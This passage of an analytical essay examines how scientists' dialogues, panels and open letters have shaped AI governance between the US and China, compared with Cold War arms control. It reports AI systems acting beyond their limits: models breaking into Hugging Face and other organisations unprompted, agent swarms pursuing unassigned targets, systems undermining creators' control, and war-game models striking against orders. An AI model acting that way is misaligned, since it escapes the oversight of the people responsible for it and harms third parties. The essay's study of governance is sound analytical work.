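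The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, had a much stronger Chinese side. About half the signatories were Chinese, including Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google the year before and begun to warn about AI, also signed the statement. The signatories wrote that AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024).

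The group proposed "red lines" that would bar developers from building AI systems that could copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The statement claimed that scientists and governments had together "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. On the second day the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers say the officials, whom they do not name, were enthusiastic. The red lines were not binding, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

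The Venice meeting of September 2024 produced the most detailed proposals, which Gardels reprinted in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The scientists wanted an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. It would get states to adopt a minimum set of precautions, such as registering powerful models, and states could deny market access to those that did not comply.

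Developers would have to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines. A system with modest abilities would need only limited testing. Once it passed an early-warning threshold, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the probability of harm is low. Engineers already write such cases in other dangerous industries. Independent experts might have to approve the case before training could continue. The scientists also wanted global funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually grow to a third of all spending on AI research and development.

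Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting, called this the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good. That is a slight exaggeration, because the Ditchley statement had already called AI safety a global public good and participants in the Beijing meeting had agreed on red lines.

Economists call something a public good when people benefit whether or not they pay for it, which tempts each of them to let the others pay. If AI safety is a public good in this sense, a government has a reason to welcome its rival's precautions and skimp on its own. Scientists had an easier case to make against missile defence, because they could argue that each superpower's own interceptors might make it less safe.

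On the second day in Venice, the group presented its statement to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Coverage in Fortune (2024) brought the group's call for national AI safety bodies to a wider public. But former leaders can only pass a message on, and the organisers named no serving American official in the audience.

In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and discussed AI systems that deceive people. The signatories said some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to require safety tests before and after release, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify. They also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the start instead of adding safeguards later.

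The signatories included people close to the Chinese state, such as the director of the AI institute at a research academy under the industry ministry. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who had signed in Venice, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun also signed. The scientists again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. On 24 July, during the dialogue, Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary for Shanghai and a Politburo member, received Hinton and other guests of the city's annual AI conference. TMTPost, which reported the meeting, did not say whether they gave him the statement.

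The fifth meeting took place in London in 2026, with Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Its subject was the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year, groups with very little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states now have. They asked states to recognise this as a common threat and coordinate to prevent it. The university's account does not mention any officials who received the declaration.

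The London declaration's subject was a better choice than Venice's if the aim was an agreement between rivals. Neither Beijing nor Washington wants criminals or terrorists to have these weapons, and neither has to accept that its own AI programme is the problem. The drawback is that the declaration mostly did not address the race between the two countries, though it did warn about losing control of increasingly autonomous systems.

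### Panels that governments set up

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a report on what researchers know about the abilities and risks of advanced AI, and asked Bengio to chair it. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the report, told China Daily that governments had many questions about AI and that there was little consensus on the technical realities. Haas expected governments to turn to experts in this situation.

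Governments that support the *International AI Safety Report* nominate members of an advisory panel but do not negotiate the text. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for the report, and its contents do not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments or of every writer. This arrangement avoids a problem of the late-1950s test ban talks, in which official scientific delegations interpreted the seismic evidence to suit their own governments. It also lets a government support the report without accepting any of its findings.

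Transformer's article *Yoshua Bengio* explains that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio said that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. He has been freer to say what they should do as a convener of the dialogues and a signatory of open letters. These roles give him several ways to be heard, but an official who dislikes his letters may trust his report less.

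The United Nations General Assembly created a second panel in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Assembly appoints its 40 members from a list proposed by the Secretary-General, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and report every year to a new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI and requires its summary to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so a panel under these rules could not have argued for the ABM Treaty.

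| | International Dialogues | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded by | Four scientists | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Choice of experts | The organisers invite them | Governments nominate the advisory panel | The Assembly appoints all 40 |
| Approval of the text | Participants sign it | The chair decides | The panel agrees it |
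| Recommendations | Specific demands | None | None allowed |

An official mandate gives scientists readers in government, and the UN panel gives smaller countries some say in choosing the experts. But states can also contest an official panel in ways they cannot contest a private meeting such as the one at Ditchley, where they had no vote on who attended. In February 2026, the United States voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members.

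The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members alongside companies, academics and civil society. Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines among his four priorities, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. The scientists in Beijing had used the same term two years earlier, as had the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. These earlier uses may have influenced Guterres, but diplomats often talk about red lines, and he had been demanding a ban on autonomous weapons since before the scientists' dialogues began.

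### Public appeals in 2025 and 2026

Some of the same scientists also appealed to the public. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, published a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing such systems until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with hundreds of other scientists, politicians, entrepreneurs and artists, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025).

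In Haas's terms, the signatories were closer to an advocacy network than to an epistemic community. An artist's signature shows that concern is widespread but adds nothing to the scientific case. The signatories also asked for far more than participants in the dialogues had. The Beijing group wanted to forbid certain abilities, whereas the statement's proposal would have stopped a whole line of development that several companies had announced as their goal.

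The letter of 13 October 2026 was narrower and more technical. Around 400 scientists from 34 countries signed it, according to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story by the Azerbaijani agency Report. They were responding to a series of accidents. Global News reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into three organisations, and Meta disclosed that its model had hacked one.

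The scientists blamed weak "sandboxes", the closed computer environments where developers test models. They wanted developers to air-gap any model capable of cyberattacks, at least at first, by keeping it on machines with no connection to outside networks. They also wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public. The scientists also argued in the letter that voluntary commitments were not enough. Six companies had signed a White House accord on safety measures in September, but it had no formal means of enforcement.

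This proposal shares some strengths with the case against missile defence. It concerns a specific piece of engineering, and an inspector could check whether a test computer has a network connection. The accidents had also created the sort of crisis in which, according to Haas, leaders look for new advice. Hinton and Bengio again signed, as did both leaders of the research programme at Canada's AI safety institute and Gillian Hadfield, whom the Canadian prime minister had just appointed to an advisory council. Several signatories could therefore press the case from official positions.

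The letter has had little visible effect so far. The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Canada's AI minister was more receptive to the general idea and had discussed an international "technology stability board" with other G7 governments, but that was in September, before the letter came out.

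### Work on verification

In 2026 two groups asked AI researchers to contribute research on arms control as well as their signatures. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, addressed a leading machine learning conference in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). They believe neither diplomats nor inspectors are ready for military AI.

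The main example comes from a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off, without opening the missile. Experts from both sides could check the instrument and agree on what a reading meant.

Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Two copies of a model may look identical but behave differently because they have received different instructions. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network to try to explain a model's behaviour in terms people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz do not think the field's methods are yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. The Venice group had proposed audits and special mechanisms on AI chips, which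 could help inspectors find out whether a country has trained a large model, but it is much harder to show that a trained model will not do something dangerous.

AI researchers have made more progress in showing commanders that a weapon could endanger its owner. Fujimoto and Benz describe 2024 experiments in which Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. The models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most chose violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders.

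These were games, and developers have since replaced the models. But the campaign against autonomous weapons has lacked this kind of argument. A general who expects his country's AI to be the best may still hesitate to rely on its advice if that advice could start a war. Fujimoto and Benz do not expect a treaty soon because governments are still working out what they want from military AI. They suggest that confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about research, may suit the present better than formal limits.

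The second call came from people who work on nuclear and biological weapons. On 8–9 April 2026, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar from universities, think tanks, governments, US national laboratories and AI companies. In an article for the Arms Control Association, three of the organisers, Shaw, Herzog and Potter, named Pugwash as their inspiration. They expected formal diplomacy to be slow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February, and negotiators at that spring's nuclear non-proliferation conference had deleted every mention of AI from the draft text, then failed to agree on a final version.

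After the Asilomar meeting, the organisers published seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control and that AI developers must help to anticipate the risks. Several companies and states have endorsed the plan to keep meeting, and the next conference is due in April 2027. The three organisers admit that most participants were already convinced, and that a process run by Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. Pugwash included Soviet scientists from the start because it was meant to address the Cold War rivalry, whereas the Asilomar meeting was meant to connect AI companies with weapons experts.

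### Persuasion and access

As with the ABM Treaty, the scientists' influence depends on whether they changed minds, reached leaders and affected what those leaders did. For the AI dialogues, the evidence of changed minds is the weakest of the three. Nobody has described an AI scientist who changed position the way Millionshchikov is said to have done.

The Chinese scientists seem to have been worried about AI before they joined the dialogues. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction, three months before he signed the Ditchley statement. Yao, who warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", had helped to found the dialogues. Both remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, which campaigns for an international agreement. The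 meetings may have given these scientists arguments, foreign allies and a reason to speak more often, which could matter a good deal in China but would be hard to detect.

IDAIS is only one of many such meetings. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, counts 12 Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West, and the think tank IAPS, which published *International AI safety dialogues*, has written a guide for people who organise them. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once ran Project Maven, takes part in talks on military AI. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that he told National Public Radio his Chinese counterparts had recently become more willing to discuss the subject, even though they considered their country behind. He thought this was because the technology had advanced and the risks had become clearer. Both changes would probably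 have happened without the talks.

The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, compared the views of people in Track II talks on AI safety with those of people who had taken part in official US–China dialogues under the last three presidents. Each group rated twelve topics by their value and by the chance that government talks would make progress. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former negotiators gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

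Meeting Chinese colleagues may make people optimistic, or optimists may be more likely to meet them. Either way, the negotiators' doubts are a reason not to judge a dialogue by how well its participants get on. Kimmel gives examples of failures the negotiators have seen. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the American defence secretary tried to use a crisis telephone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

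The evidence of access is better, at least in Beijing. Chinese officials received two of the five IDAIS statements in person, and participants such as Fu Ying have inside knowledge of the government. The Politburo also hears from Chinese experts who have not signed the statements. Zheng Nanning briefed it on AI in April 2025, and that July he warned about losing control of self-improving AI systems, as AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* reports. If the leadership took that danger seriously, it could have learned of it from him without help from foreigners.

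In the 1960s, the Americans who talked to Soviet scientists had often just left White House jobs or were about to start them. Some participants in today's Track II talks on AI, however, told National Public Radio that the Trump administration was less engaged with them than previous administrations had been. Messages about AI safety may therefore be reaching the Chinese government more easily than the American one.

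Zhang Ya-Qin has made the strongest claim for the dialogues' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, an announcement of the Venice meeting, he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. But he is a founder of the dialogues and was praising his own project, much as Millionshchikov's office did in 1972, and he named no policy. In July 2025, China published an action plan on global AI governance, with detailed safety proposals, at the Shanghai conference that Hinton and his colleagues attended. The plan came out within days of their Shanghai statement, so that statement is unlikely to have shaped it, though an earlier one could have.

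In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the one decision that an informed participant directly credits to Track II talks. Shanahan said it was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among unofficial experts on that exact subject. He was referring to talks on military AI, not to IDAIS, whose lists of signatories do not include him.

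His claim is plausible, but the pledge, like the ABM Treaty, mostly ruled out something that neither side was about to do. The United States had already made human control of nuclear weapons its policy in 2022, and there is no sign that China wanted to hand that control to a machine. The talks may well have helped by finding the wording and showing each government that the other would accept it, even if nobody had to change their mind.

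Officials also use these meetings to float their own ideas. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, recalled that her side had used Track II talks to suggest ways to restart contacts between the two militaries. Officials then took the ideas back into formal negotiations. An observer who saw only the meeting and the later agreement might have credited the experts with a proposal that came from the White House.

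### The US–China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping first announced talks on AI safety in May 2026 but gave few details, according to Kimmel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that a round of discussions in September was part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House then said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two leaders also agreed to set up a channel for safety warnings, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

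None of these accounts credits scientists with the idea. The attack on Hugging Face and the employees' letter came after the May announcement, so they could not have prompted it. The October letter proposed an incident registry after the two governments had already agreed on their warning channel. The IDAIS meetings came earlier, and the Venice statement had asked for arrangements to report incidents, but only this overlap in content and timing connects them to the dialogue. Governments have set up hotlines for dangerous technology since 1963, so they had little need for scientists to suggest another.

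The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the agenda in November, before he left for another summit in China. He was speaking to the National Committee on US–China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues and had just chosen Beran as its next president. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, officials would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep human judgment in charge. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent wanted neither country to have illusions about their differences on AI.

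Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of working together to keep AI under human control.

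This agreement would go well beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make. He also said that experts still lacked concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. AI researchers could help write these scenarios. Before the September summit, Kimmel had suggested that both governments ask companies, academics and safety organisations what the talks should cover.

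In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Days earlier, Washington had moved to further restrict China's access to AI technology, and Chinese officials were threatening countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expected the new chip limits to test the improvement in relations. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue had held a full session of its own by the end of the month.

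## Whether the model fits a field run by companies

The scientists who argued against missile defence in the 1960s had mostly worked for universities and the government, and they had no obvious financial stake in interceptors. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI own shares in the companies that make it, which is an obvious reason to doubt that they can play the same role. Another is that AI experts disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The heads of AI companies also often have the best access to politicians, and a strong interest in what those politicians decide. Finally, diplomats designed arms control for weapons that states owned, whereas AI is general-purpose software that private firms develop.

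### Independence

A government learns from an expert only if the expert would have said something different had the evidence been different. People whose salary and savings depend on one company have a reason to avoid conclusions that would hurt it, and may do so without noticing. Outsiders could correct for this by checking the evidence, but the companies control the models and much of the data.

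The problem has grown as the field has moved out of universities. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that nearly 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. Companies built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010. Researchers can leave a company to speak freely, as Hinton did in 2023, but they lose access to its unreleased models. Governments therefore often have to choose between independent advisers and well-informed ones.

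Defenders of the comparison reply that Cold War experts were not independent either. Many were insiders who had worked on weapons, and some of them opposed missile defence anyway. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks advisers must have no interests. But defence money and company shares create different incentives. The US government paid for the scientists' advice and suffered if it was bad, so it had some reason to want the truth. An AI company pays its scientists, while a government acts on what they say and the public bears much of the risk. The Pentagon could also cancel one weapon and buy another. A company that sells little except AI models would find it much harder to accept that its models were too dangerous to sell.

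Medicine offers some evidence that profit affects expert judgement. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Readers can allow for this because they know which result the manufacturer wants. The direction of bias is harder to predict in AI. Researchers with shares in an AI company might play down the danger to prevent regulation, or exaggerate it to make the product sound powerful or to encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. If a government assumed that company scientists were understating the danger, it could correct in the wrong direction.

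### The intelligence explosion paper

A September 2026 paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, shows how experts might handle this problem. It examines whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Four of its 22 authors list a company among their affiliations: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Jack Clark and the economist Anton Korinek of Anthropic. Most of the others work at universities or non-profits, and they include Hinton and Bengio. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the paper as a working paper from two research centres, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Cambridge AI Safety and Policy.

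The argument begins with a feedback loop. Better AI systems amount to a larger research workforce, which produces still better systems. Against this, ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To compare the two effects, the authors write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The authors assume that once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies its percentage growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

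Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of A would then take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months.

Readers can check this and see how uncertain it is without any company's help, much as Soviet scientists could check the arithmetic on interceptors. Ho and Whitfill based their estimates on the number of published authors, a rough measure of research labour. In two of the three areas, their 90 per cent range for r extends below 1, where progress would fade. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have depended on it. If experiments need ever more computing power as models grow, the explosion may not happen.

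Outsiders have a harder time checking how close the companies are to automating their research. The paper uses some independent measurements of this but also relies on the companies' own figures. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the data policymakers need exists only inside the companies. They want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much research AI does, how fast it is progressing, and how they divide their spending between people and computing power. They also suggest outside auditors, possibly working inside the companies, and limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period.

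These measures would constrain the employers of four of the authors, which is some evidence that company pay did not dictate the conclusions. The reports could also prove the authors wrong, for instance by showing that a shortage of computing power was holding research back. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to change course when the evidence turned against them, and the authors at least seem prepared to face such evidence, since they are asking for it.

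However, large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and investors may like to hear that AI will soon improve itself. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company authors knew of figures that would have weakened the argument but couldn't share them. The paper's general theory doesn't depend much on trusting companies, but its case for urgency partly does, and will until governments can check the figures themselves.

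### How much experts agree

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, but they disagree about whether AI threatens humanity. In December 2024 Hinton said there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it would wipe people out within thirty years. Bengio also considers extinction a serious possibility. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that such fears were "preposterously ridiculous".

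LeCun argues that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will be able to give machines safe objectives. He also thinks that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, because they do not understand the physical world and cannot really plan. Hinton and Bengio answer that a modern system's objectives emerge from training instead of being written directly by engineers, and that nobody can yet inspect them reliably. A capable system might also seek control without any human-like urge to dominate, because control is useful for almost any goal.

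Recent events have weakened parts of LeCun's case. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that engineers cannot yet reliably control what their systems pursue. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, which seems to require some planning. But none of this shows that extinction is likely, and language models could still fall short of human abilities in other ways.

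Financial interest does not explain the disagreement very well. LeCun worked for Meta until late 2025 and then founded his own AI company, but Amodei also has an enormous stake in the industry, and he thinks the danger is serious.

Surveys suggest that the wider field is divided too. In late 2023 Katja Grace, who had earlier studied Szilard's warnings, and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, though about 70 per cent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, so people particularly interested in the subject may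 be overrepresented.

In a smaller survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, Severin Field found that 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals can all give a system reasons to seek resources and control. The least worried experts also tended to know least about such ideas. Perhaps the arguments persuade people who study them, but it is equally possible that only worried people study them. Both surveys took place before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some opinions.

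One group among those who take the danger seriously looks much more like Haas's epistemic community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe it in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority. The community recruits people and develops its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members then work in companies, universities and policy organisations. Ahmed and her colleagues think anyone judging the community's claims about AI needs to understand the moral convictions tied to them.

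Haas's theory requires shared convictions, but they make it harder to tell whether members agree because each has examined the evidence or because they joined a group that already held the view. The arms control experts had the same problem on a smaller scale, since many of them had met at the same seminar in Massachusetts.

A few donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Cold War experts also had wealthy patrons. The Ford Foundation, for example, helped pay for the arms control centre that Paul Doty founded at Harvard in the 1970s. But some of AI safety's patrons have invested in the companies that the field is supposed to scrutinise. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, who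 co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre where Belfield worked. Someone who believes that Anthropic makes AI safer could sensibly support both the company and its critics. Still, a politician who hears the same warning from a company and a non-profit may not realise that the two have shared some backers.

Researchers who study present harms such as bias mostly work separately from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from major conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations were within either the safety or the ethics community. The division that Stix and Maas hoped to bridge in 2021 had therefore lasted.

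Adler's case required only that experts support the same policy for the same main reason. AI experts seem closest to this on outside testing, accident reporting and secure containment. An expert who doubts that AI could cause human extinction can still think that a company should not connect a system capable of hacking to the internet. Agreeing to slow AI development is much harder, because it depends on how much danger more capable systems would bring, and how soon. Herman Kahn saw a majority of scientists against missile defence, but no survey has found a similar majority of AI experts for slower progress.

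### Company heads as advisers

Company heads can reach politicians more easily than most academics can, and some are experts themselves. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, a former researcher, asked the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was beginning to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a swarm of agents could act together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

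His first step was to give outside evaluators much the same access to each company's systems as an employee has. Anthropic committed to this at once. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would require the US government to relax competition law. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

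The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the plan within days. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither he nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less supportive. Trump refused to slow down, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

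Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that all his proposals help Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had cited bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf replies that supervisors can do their job only because the law makes banks admit them and the state can impose large fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned far less than the employees they worked beside, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people with an interest in the company.

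The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a similar complaint, and says that Anthropic has since agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is correct, the company is paying a firm that is supposed to judge it. The magazine also argues that heavy regulation would protect large companies from new competitors. Trump had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. On this view, Amodei's request for rules is not evidence that the rules would hurt him.

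This is a serious objection to self-regulation, but Amodei has asked for more than that. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June he called for compulsory outside testing and an agency with the power to block or withdraw dangerous models. His September essay also asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators. Karpf therefore goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. But an agency's staff would have to learn about frontier models mainly from the companies.

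Company heads can make their advice more credible by making sacrifices. Besides the training delay it announced in November, Anthropic was holding back new frontier releases until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, except in safety research. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic was making a real sacrifice, though a delay of about six weeks was short compared with the year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The physicists who opposed missile defence did not have to prove themselves this way, because few people suspected them of wanting to sell a rival product.

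### What the White House accepted

On 29 September, less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. The controls are supposed to cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to prevent models from hacking other systems.

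Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or specify a common testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after facing quite different tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

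| Subject | Amodei's September essay | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators inside the company with employee-like access | An independent outside auditor or evaluator |
| Findings | Evaluators may publish them | The auditor reports to a board committee |
| Cooperation between companies | Common standards and limits on the pace of progress | Regular meetings on standards and best practice |
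| Legal force | Governments should make all frontier companies admit evaluators | Voluntary, with laws possible later |

The accord came closest to Amodei's plan where the companies could act without any new law. He had wanted to slow progress, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This looks like the selective listening that Gottstein and Matz describe in politicians. The White House may also have been working on the accord before the essay appeared, so the overlap does not show that Amodei influenced the accord.

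Amodei had far better access to the president than most scientists ever get, and his main competitors publicly supported him, but he still did not get the policy he most wanted. His access had some value, since journalists and legislators can ask about the promised outside audits. The Financial Express' *AI’s safety reckoning* (2026) argues that AI companies "cannot simultaneously be racers, rule-makers, and referees". Under the accord, the companies still choose their own auditors and will write the common standards at their meetings.

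### Software made by private firms

The ABM Treaty limited objects that two governments owned and could count. An agreement between states on AI would also have to control what private companies do, often with software that has ordinary civilian uses.

On 13 July 2026, Pugwash brought 20 specialists to Rome, including some from industry, to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. The resulting report, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that traditional arms control models offer useful lessons but "cannot be transferred directly to AI", because AI is not a single weapon system and private companies do much of the development. The report summarises the discussion and is not a formal Pugwash position.

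The Rome report recommends several layers of rules, such as legal bans, political commitments, export controls and industry codes. It suggests that governments could, for example, restrict silent software updates to military systems or agree not to attack one another's nuclear command systems. It also says that difficulty with verification should not prevent early agreement on basic rules, such as never letting AI make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

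Pugwash wants governments to focus on military uses of AI rather than try to regulate all AI development. This makes an agreement more practical and is closer to what Pugwash has always done. But it leaves out the danger that most worries Amodei and Chan and colleagues, because a company could lose control of a system that had no military purpose. Rules on weapons would do little to help researchers who want to limit self-improving AI.

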